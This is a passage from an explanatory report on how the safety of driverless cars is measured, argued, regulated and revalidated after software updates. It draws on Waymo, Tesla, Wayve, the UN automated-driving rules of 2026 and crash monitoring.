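IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the results show these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because it relies on mileage data that only the company collects.

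### Why this does not validate a purely end-to-end driver

Waymo's record applies to a complete service, which includes the lidar, maps and checking layer described earlier, as well as staff who can advise a car remotely when its software has low confidence. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Because the crash rate reflects how well all of this works together, it doesn't show how often the learned part would have crashed by itself.

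Suppose Waymo's learned driver planned a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles and the checking layer stopped 95% of them. The cars would follow a dangerous path once every 2 million miles. A driver that planned dangerous paths equally often but had no checking layer would follow them 20 times as often. Waymo could provide better evidence about end-to-end driving by publishing how often its checking layer rejects a path and what would have happened if the car had followed it.

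Wayve's driving system uses no high-definition maps, and its London cars have no lidar. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, even those that run driverless services. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco. It had 41 crashes that people might have reported to the police, but it published too little mileage data for a comparison.

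Waymo's record helps Wayve in a more limited way. It shows that a driverless service can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. Wayve could use Waymo's method to measure its own safety, but it would need data from miles driven by its own system.

### Tesla's figures and missing mileage

Tesla's design is closer to Wayve's, because it also relies on an end-to-end model without lidar. In November 2025, Tesla reported on its safety page that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) drove about 5 million miles per major collision, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Tesla counts a collision as major if it triggers an airbag or a similar restraint. By those figures, cars using the supervised system have major collisions at about a seventh of the average rate.

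As in London, the people supervising may have prevented most of the collisions. Tesla drivers can also switch the system off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction. Many of the cars in the national average are much older than the Teslas and lack automatic emergency braking, which would give Tesla an advantage even if its driving model did not improve safety.

The mix of roads can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tesla's system and human drivers both crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities. If the system drives 80% of its miles on motorways, it averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 crashes per million miles. If human drivers drive 30% of theirs there, they average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. The system appears to crash about half as often, although it is no safer on either kind of road. To remove this effect, Tesla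 would need to compare similar cars on the same kinds of road, as IIHS and Waymo partly do by excluding freeways.

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car, so its first miles were supervised too. Tesla has to report crashes to the same federal database that IIHS used, but it withheld the descriptions of its early crashes as confidential. Without them, nobody outside the company can judge who caused a crash or whether an ordinary driver would have reported it.

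A crash count also needs a matching mileage. Suppose a robotaxi company reports ten crashes, but outsiders cannot tell whether two or eight of them were serious enough to report to the police, or whether the cars drove 500,000 miles or 2 million. The rate of police-reportable crashes could be anywhere from 1 to 16 per million miles. The human rate in the IIHS study is about 4, so the cars could be much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous.

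Other companies also leave out the figures needed for a comparison. Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, began driverless rides in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026. It has driven more than a million autonomous miles in the city, but CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas* reports that some of those miles were driven with safety operators in the car and that Motional would not say what share was driverless. Wayve's Kaity Fischer says in Highways News' *Wayve's Fischer says London driverless car novelty will wear off 'within minutes'* that the company's cars run "24/7, 365" in London, the United States, Tokyo and Germany. Without the number of miles, takeovers and crashes in each place, readers can't calculate a safety rate for any of them.

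## Making the safety case, winning approval and revalidating after updates

Recorded drives, simulations, runtime checks and road miles each provide part of the evidence needed to judge whether a car is safe enough. A safety case combines them into one argument. It starts with a top claim about a stated use, breaks that claim into sub-claims and gives evidence for each. A thorough safety case also lists defeaters, which are doubts that would overturn a claim if true.

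### A small safety case for London

An invented driverless service could make this top claim: "Version 12 of the software, driving this model of car with nobody supervising, in the named boroughs and in rain of up to 10 mm an hour, injures fewer people per kilometre than unimpaired human drivers do there, and does not raise the risk to any group of road users." Six sub-claims could support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
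|---|---|---|
| The car stays within its ODD | Tests just inside and outside each limit; records of journeys it refused | The car mistakes light snow for rain |
| The driving model rarely plans a dangerous path | Simulated tests, searches for rare failures, matching track tests | The simulator and the model share training data that lacks the same hazard |
| A runtime check stops most dangerous paths | Tests on the model's own failures | The check relies on the model's detections |
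| After a fault, the car stops safely | Track tests with a camera, computer or power supply disconnected | The car stops where it blocks a fire engine |
| Road results agree with the predictions | Supervised miles, with every takeover replayed | Simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones |
| The company will notice and correct new problems | Monitoring records and practice drills | Some serious events never enter the records |

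A reviewer also has to check that the sub-claims together support the top claim. Suppose the model plans one dangerous path every 10,000 km, the runtime check stops 95% of them, and one in ten of the remaining paths injures someone. The service then injures one person per 2 million km, half the human rate of one per million km used in earlier examples. If the check turns out to rely on the model's detections and stops only 60%, the service injures one person per 250,000 km, four times the human rate, even though the other five rows of the table have not changed.

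The developer can answer a defeater by improving the car or by narrowing the claim. For example, if the car does mistake light snow for rain, the developer could narrow the claim by suspending the service whenever the temperature falls below 3 °C.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, helps a reviewer find what a safety case has left out. It lists topics that the case has to address, with detailed prompts under each, and the developer has to justify setting a prompt aside. Someone independent of the development team then assesses the case. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a particular road test.

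The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds once the cars are in service. For the runtime check, the developer could count how often a car passes within half a metre of a pedestrian without the check intervening. A rise in that number would cast doubt on the sub-claim before anyone was hurt.

In October 2026 the European Commission presented evidence that such measurements can indicate danger. It used recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The results appear in a list of UN documents kept by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. For a randomly chosen crash and stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time (a score of 0.883). But the drivers were human, and an end-to-end model might keep a generous distance and crash for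 other reasons.

AMLAS, which stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York. It concentrates on the learned component and has six stages:

1. **Scope:** State what the component does and which of the vehicle's safety requirements depend on it.
2. **Requirements:** Turn these into measurable requirements for the model.
3. **Data:** Show that the training and test data suit those requirements.
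4. **Learning:** Justify the choice of model and how the developers trained it.
5. **Verification:** Test the model on data that played no part in its development.
6. **Deployment:** Show that it still meets the requirements inside the vehicle, and that the vehicle can cope with its errors.

At each stage, the developer produces evidence and an argument that the evidence is good enough. An end-to-end driving model has no separate pedestrian detector, so the requirements in stage 2 must describe what the whole car does, and stage 5 needs closed-loop tests. After retraining the model, the developer has to revisit stages 3 to 6, even if the requirements stay the same.

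### What Wayve has made public

Wayve has a safety framework, which it calls Safety 2.0, but it has not published the safety case for its London cars. Some of its public work is relevant to individual sub-claims. The GAIA-2 paper explains how one of its simulators works, and OASISS offers a way to judge its data. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes kinds of evidence that a case for Wayve's system should contain.

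Outsiders still can't see Wayve's top-level safety claim, its pass marks, the failures its tests found or the doubts it considers unresolved. They also don't know what evidence it has that the car can stop safely without a person's help. Wayve could publish the claims and the main results without revealing the network's weights.

Any safety case for the present London service would also need rewriting before the cars could drive without a safety driver. The present case can rely on that driver to catch errors, so its top claim is about the car and driver together.

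### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving at Level 3 and above. They share most of their technical content but differ in legal effect, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides what to put into its own law.

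Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, later than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* suggested in June, when it reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. Even once the regulation is in force, driverless cars will not automatically be allowed on public roads, because each country still has to issue its own approval, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

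Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, describes the main duties:

- **Safety management:** The manufacturer runs an organisation-wide system for managing safety, from development to the end of the vehicle's life, with regular internal and external audits.
- **Credible tests:** It tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and shows that its simulators are accurate enough for their purpose. The authority can demand demonstrations or further tests.
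- **Safety case:** It argues, with evidence, that the remaining risk is reasonable in the stated ODD.
- **In-service reporting:** It monitors the cars, investigates safety problems, reports them to the authorities and uses what it learns to update its analysis of hazards.

The car must also store data about its automated driving in a form that investigators can retrieve. With an end-to-end model, this data may show what the car did but not why.

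The draft's requirements for the driving itself are broad, including two that specify no numbers. One is that the automated driving system (ADS) must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The other is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision".

### Argument and audit or fixed pass marks

The lack of numbers was deliberate. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

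A safety case suits a learned driver better than a fixed list of tests. If regulators published 100 track tests, a developer could train its network on thousands of variations of those scenes without making it much safer elsewhere. Even if the tests were secret, a system that fails 3% of such scenes would have about a 5% chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰). A fixed list would also fit neither a London robotaxi nor a motorway lorry well, whereas a safety case can address the risks of each.

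Critics with opposing interests both want clearer measures. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, supported adopting the GTR but told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that nobody can currently quantify the "competent and careful" standard. It also objected that the draft sets no point at which validation is sufficient, so manufacturers could face endless testing. Consumer Reports (2026), which campaigns for car buyers, wants objective criteria so the regulator can check a manufacturer's claims. It warns that a safety case without independent review could become "a documentation exercise".

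A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An independent adviser had also taken part. An outside reviewer is therefore useful only if they have the time, skill and authority to look for defeaters.

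The UN texts leave some of this review poorly defined. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no specific provision for assessing them. A guidance document should help authorities apply the rules consistently, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), it could be adopted in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could take effect. Consistency matters because countries recognise one another's approvals, so a lenient authority could affect roads in other countries.

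Safety arguments and audits suit an end-to-end driver better than a fixed list of tests, but they need some measurable minimum standard. When an authority uses its power to demand further tests, it could choose secret scenarios, define failure in advance and require the developer to report every result. Developers would then find it harder to make up for weak driving with a persuasive document.

### Changes that could affect end-to-end models

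The UN group is considering how its rules should treat end-to-end systems. In October 2026, Japan listed three concerns: limited insight into how the system makes decisions, difficulty reproducing its behaviour and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. It proposed that, before drafting any amendments, the group discuss whether these systems need their own requirements. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

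The Netherlands has proposed a management system for AI that would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One stated aim is to avoid re-approving every model update. This would make frequent releases practical, but it would also mean relying on the company's process to catch a bad update.

A British proposal could matter even more to Wayve. It considers letting authorities approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as they already do with some components, so that Wayve could avoid repeating the whole assessment for each carmaker. The proposal acknowledges that splitting the requirements could be difficult, that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests keeping some validation in the vehicle. This would be essential for an end-to-end model because a different camera position or braking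 system can change how the car behaves.

### Britain's two routes

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Lewis (2026), in *Driverless cars in London*, quotes the commissions' reason for drawing a clear line between assistance and automation: "Humans either pay attention or they do not." Someone allowed to look away can't reasonably be blamed for missing a hazard. The Act therefore makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The government expects to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

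An earlier route for passenger services opened on 15 May 2026. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency can now issue permits for trials with or without a safety driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A service that resembles a taxi also needs consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is TfL.

Wayve and Uber used the older private hire system instead, under which the person in the driving seat remains legally responsible even while the software is driving. The service could therefore start without a driverless permit, but TfL's licence is not evidence that the car can drive safely alone. By 4 September, no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London.

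### The United States, the EU and China

The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall afterwards. The country voted for the UN rules but has no national performance standard for automated driving. It began work on one in March 2026. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), any such standard must use objective terms and tests. American rules could therefore set fixed pass marks, which the UN texts avoid.

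Congress is also considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers to certify their own safety cases and let each company deploy up to 90,000 vehicles under an exemption, up from 2,500. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February and was waiting for the full committee in May. A rival Senate bill would ban the use of a system outside its ODD. The House draft would also require companies to report their automated mileage every quarter, according to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026). Outsiders need that figure to turn crash counts into rates.

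In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 soon after the UN process ends.

China's representative told the UN working party in January that the country's national rules would build on the draft GTR but add more specific provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

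### What an update does to the evidence

All of these systems have to deal with software that keeps changing. Under a UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model counts as a new version that must be validated and assessed again before release. This is sensible for an end-to-end driving model, because retraining it to improve one behaviour can change any other.

But a small fleet cannot validate each version from its road record alone. The 15 London cars in the earlier example drive 547,500 miles a year, so monthly releases would leave each version with about 46,000 miles. Human drivers crash once per 304,000 miles by the benchmark used earlier. A version that crashed at the same rate would have an 86% chance of completing its month without a crash, and one that crashed twice as often would have a 74% chance, so a crash-free month barely helps engineers tell the two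 apart.

Releasing updates less often would delay fixes, so developers need to find out what each update changed and how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Regression suites and shadow running

A regression suite, a fixed collection of tests that every new version has to pass, is the quickest way to catch the return of an old fault. If the new version passes 10,000 randomly chosen scenarios that the old one also passed, engineers can be 95% confident that the update broke fewer than about 3 in 10,000 scenarios of that kind. This estimate doesn't apply to situations missing from the suite. The result also loses value if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes, so some scenarios should be kept hidden from the development team.

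In shadow running, the new version receives live sensor data and plans paths while the old version, or a person, drives. This tests the new version on real streets without putting anyone at risk. At 30 km/h and ten plans a second, the London fleet would produce about 88 million plans a month. If one in 100,000 differed substantially from the old version's, engineers would have about 880 cases to examine.

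They would still need to replay those cases in simulation, because shadow running is an open-loop test and cannot show whether the new version would correct its own errors. Running two models at once also takes extra computing power, which a car designed for one may not have.

### Staged release

A staged release sends an update to a few cars first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad update, and engineers can return those cars to the old version. How quickly a staged release reveals a fault depends on the size of the fleet.

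Suppose an update causes one crash every 20,000 miles. If the London service installs it on one car for two weeks, that car drives 1,400 miles and has only a 7% chance of crashing because of the fault. A company with 300 cars could install the update on 30 of them and drive 42,000 miles in the same time, which raises the chance of at least one such crash to 88%. The larger company is more likely to discover the fault, but it would have about two crashes on average. Both should watch for near misses and interventions by the runtime check, which could reveal the fault sooner.

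### Giving old miles partial credit

Bayesian methods let engineers combine old and new evidence. A simple version gives each old mile a weight w between 0 and 1. If nobody has crashed, and engineers start by treating all crash rates as equally likely, the probability that the new version crashes more often than the human rate λ is

P(worse than human) = e^(−λ(n + wm))

Here n is the new version's mileage and m is the old version's. The old mileage counts in full when w = 1 and not at all when w = 0, in which case the developer has to start collecting evidence again.

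The choice of w matters a great deal with monthly updates because earlier miles lose value at each one. If each update preserves half the value of earlier miles, the London fleet's total credit can never exceed about 91,000 miles (46,000 + 23,000 + 11,500 and so on). At 90%, the limit is about 456,000. The fleet could reach the 910,000 crash-free miles needed for 95% confidence only if each update preserved at least 95% of the value of earlier miles, and even then it would take years.

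No test directly measures w. Similar results in the regression suite and shadow running can justify a higher value, but a rare new fault may not appear in either. Suppose one update in 100 introduces a fault that raises the crash rate from one per million miles to one per 100,000. The old version's mileage cannot show whether this update has the fault, no matter how large it is. A crash-free month in London would reduce the probability of the fault only from 1% to about 0.7%.

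Miles driven before an update are therefore useful evidence about the parts of the service that have not changed, such as the brakes, the remote staff and the kinds of situation that occur on its streets. To assess the new model, the developer has to rely more on tests that compare it with the old one. Road mileage can support these tests but cannot replace them, at least until the fleet is much larger.

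### What monitoring has caught

Crash reports have helped uncover problems in cars already on the road. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance between June and December 2025. It says its follow-up under the crash-reporting rules contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. The crash counts do not show which technology is safer, because they come without figures for miles driven.

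The construction-zone failures that led California to ban Waymo's cars from motorways in November 2026 show why a company has to monitor more than crashes. A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything could hit a road worker the next time. Work zones were already known to be difficult, as the research models in *Safe2Drive* hit something on more than a third of such routes. Waymo's strong record on city streets could not show that its cars would handle motorway closures, which have different signs, speeds and layouts.

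Some failures appear only when many cars meet the same problem. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city has raised concerns about Waymo's cars after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut. After a large power cut in December 2025, Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The power cut caused a surge in these requests.

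A hypothetical fleet has 800 cars, and each normally asks for 30 seconds of help every four hours. Remote staff then handle fewer than two requests at a time on average. If each car asks every five minutes during a power cut, that rises to 80. Even if every car passed a test at a single dead traffic light, cars waiting for help could still block the city's streets. The European Commission has proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

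The US investigations into Tesla concern both the software and the people supervising it. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with Full Self-Driving engaged. Pre-release tests should look for such basic errors, but a supervised system can reach customers while still making them because the driver is supposed to intervene.

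That safeguard fails if the driver is asleep. In September 2026, a member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on the misuse of Tesla's systems, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). No regression suite for the driving model would find this problem, because it comes from how people behave once the car seems to need little help. Developers also have to test the driver-monitoring system and measure how attentive people remain after months of use.

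A software fix also needs its own validation. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district said that five of the incidents there happened in November, after Waymo had updated the software to correct the problem. Replaying the original incidents would have shown whether the new version stopped in those scenes. To test whether it stopped for school buses in general, engineers would also have had to vary the bus's position, the traffic around it and how much of its stop sign the cameras could see.
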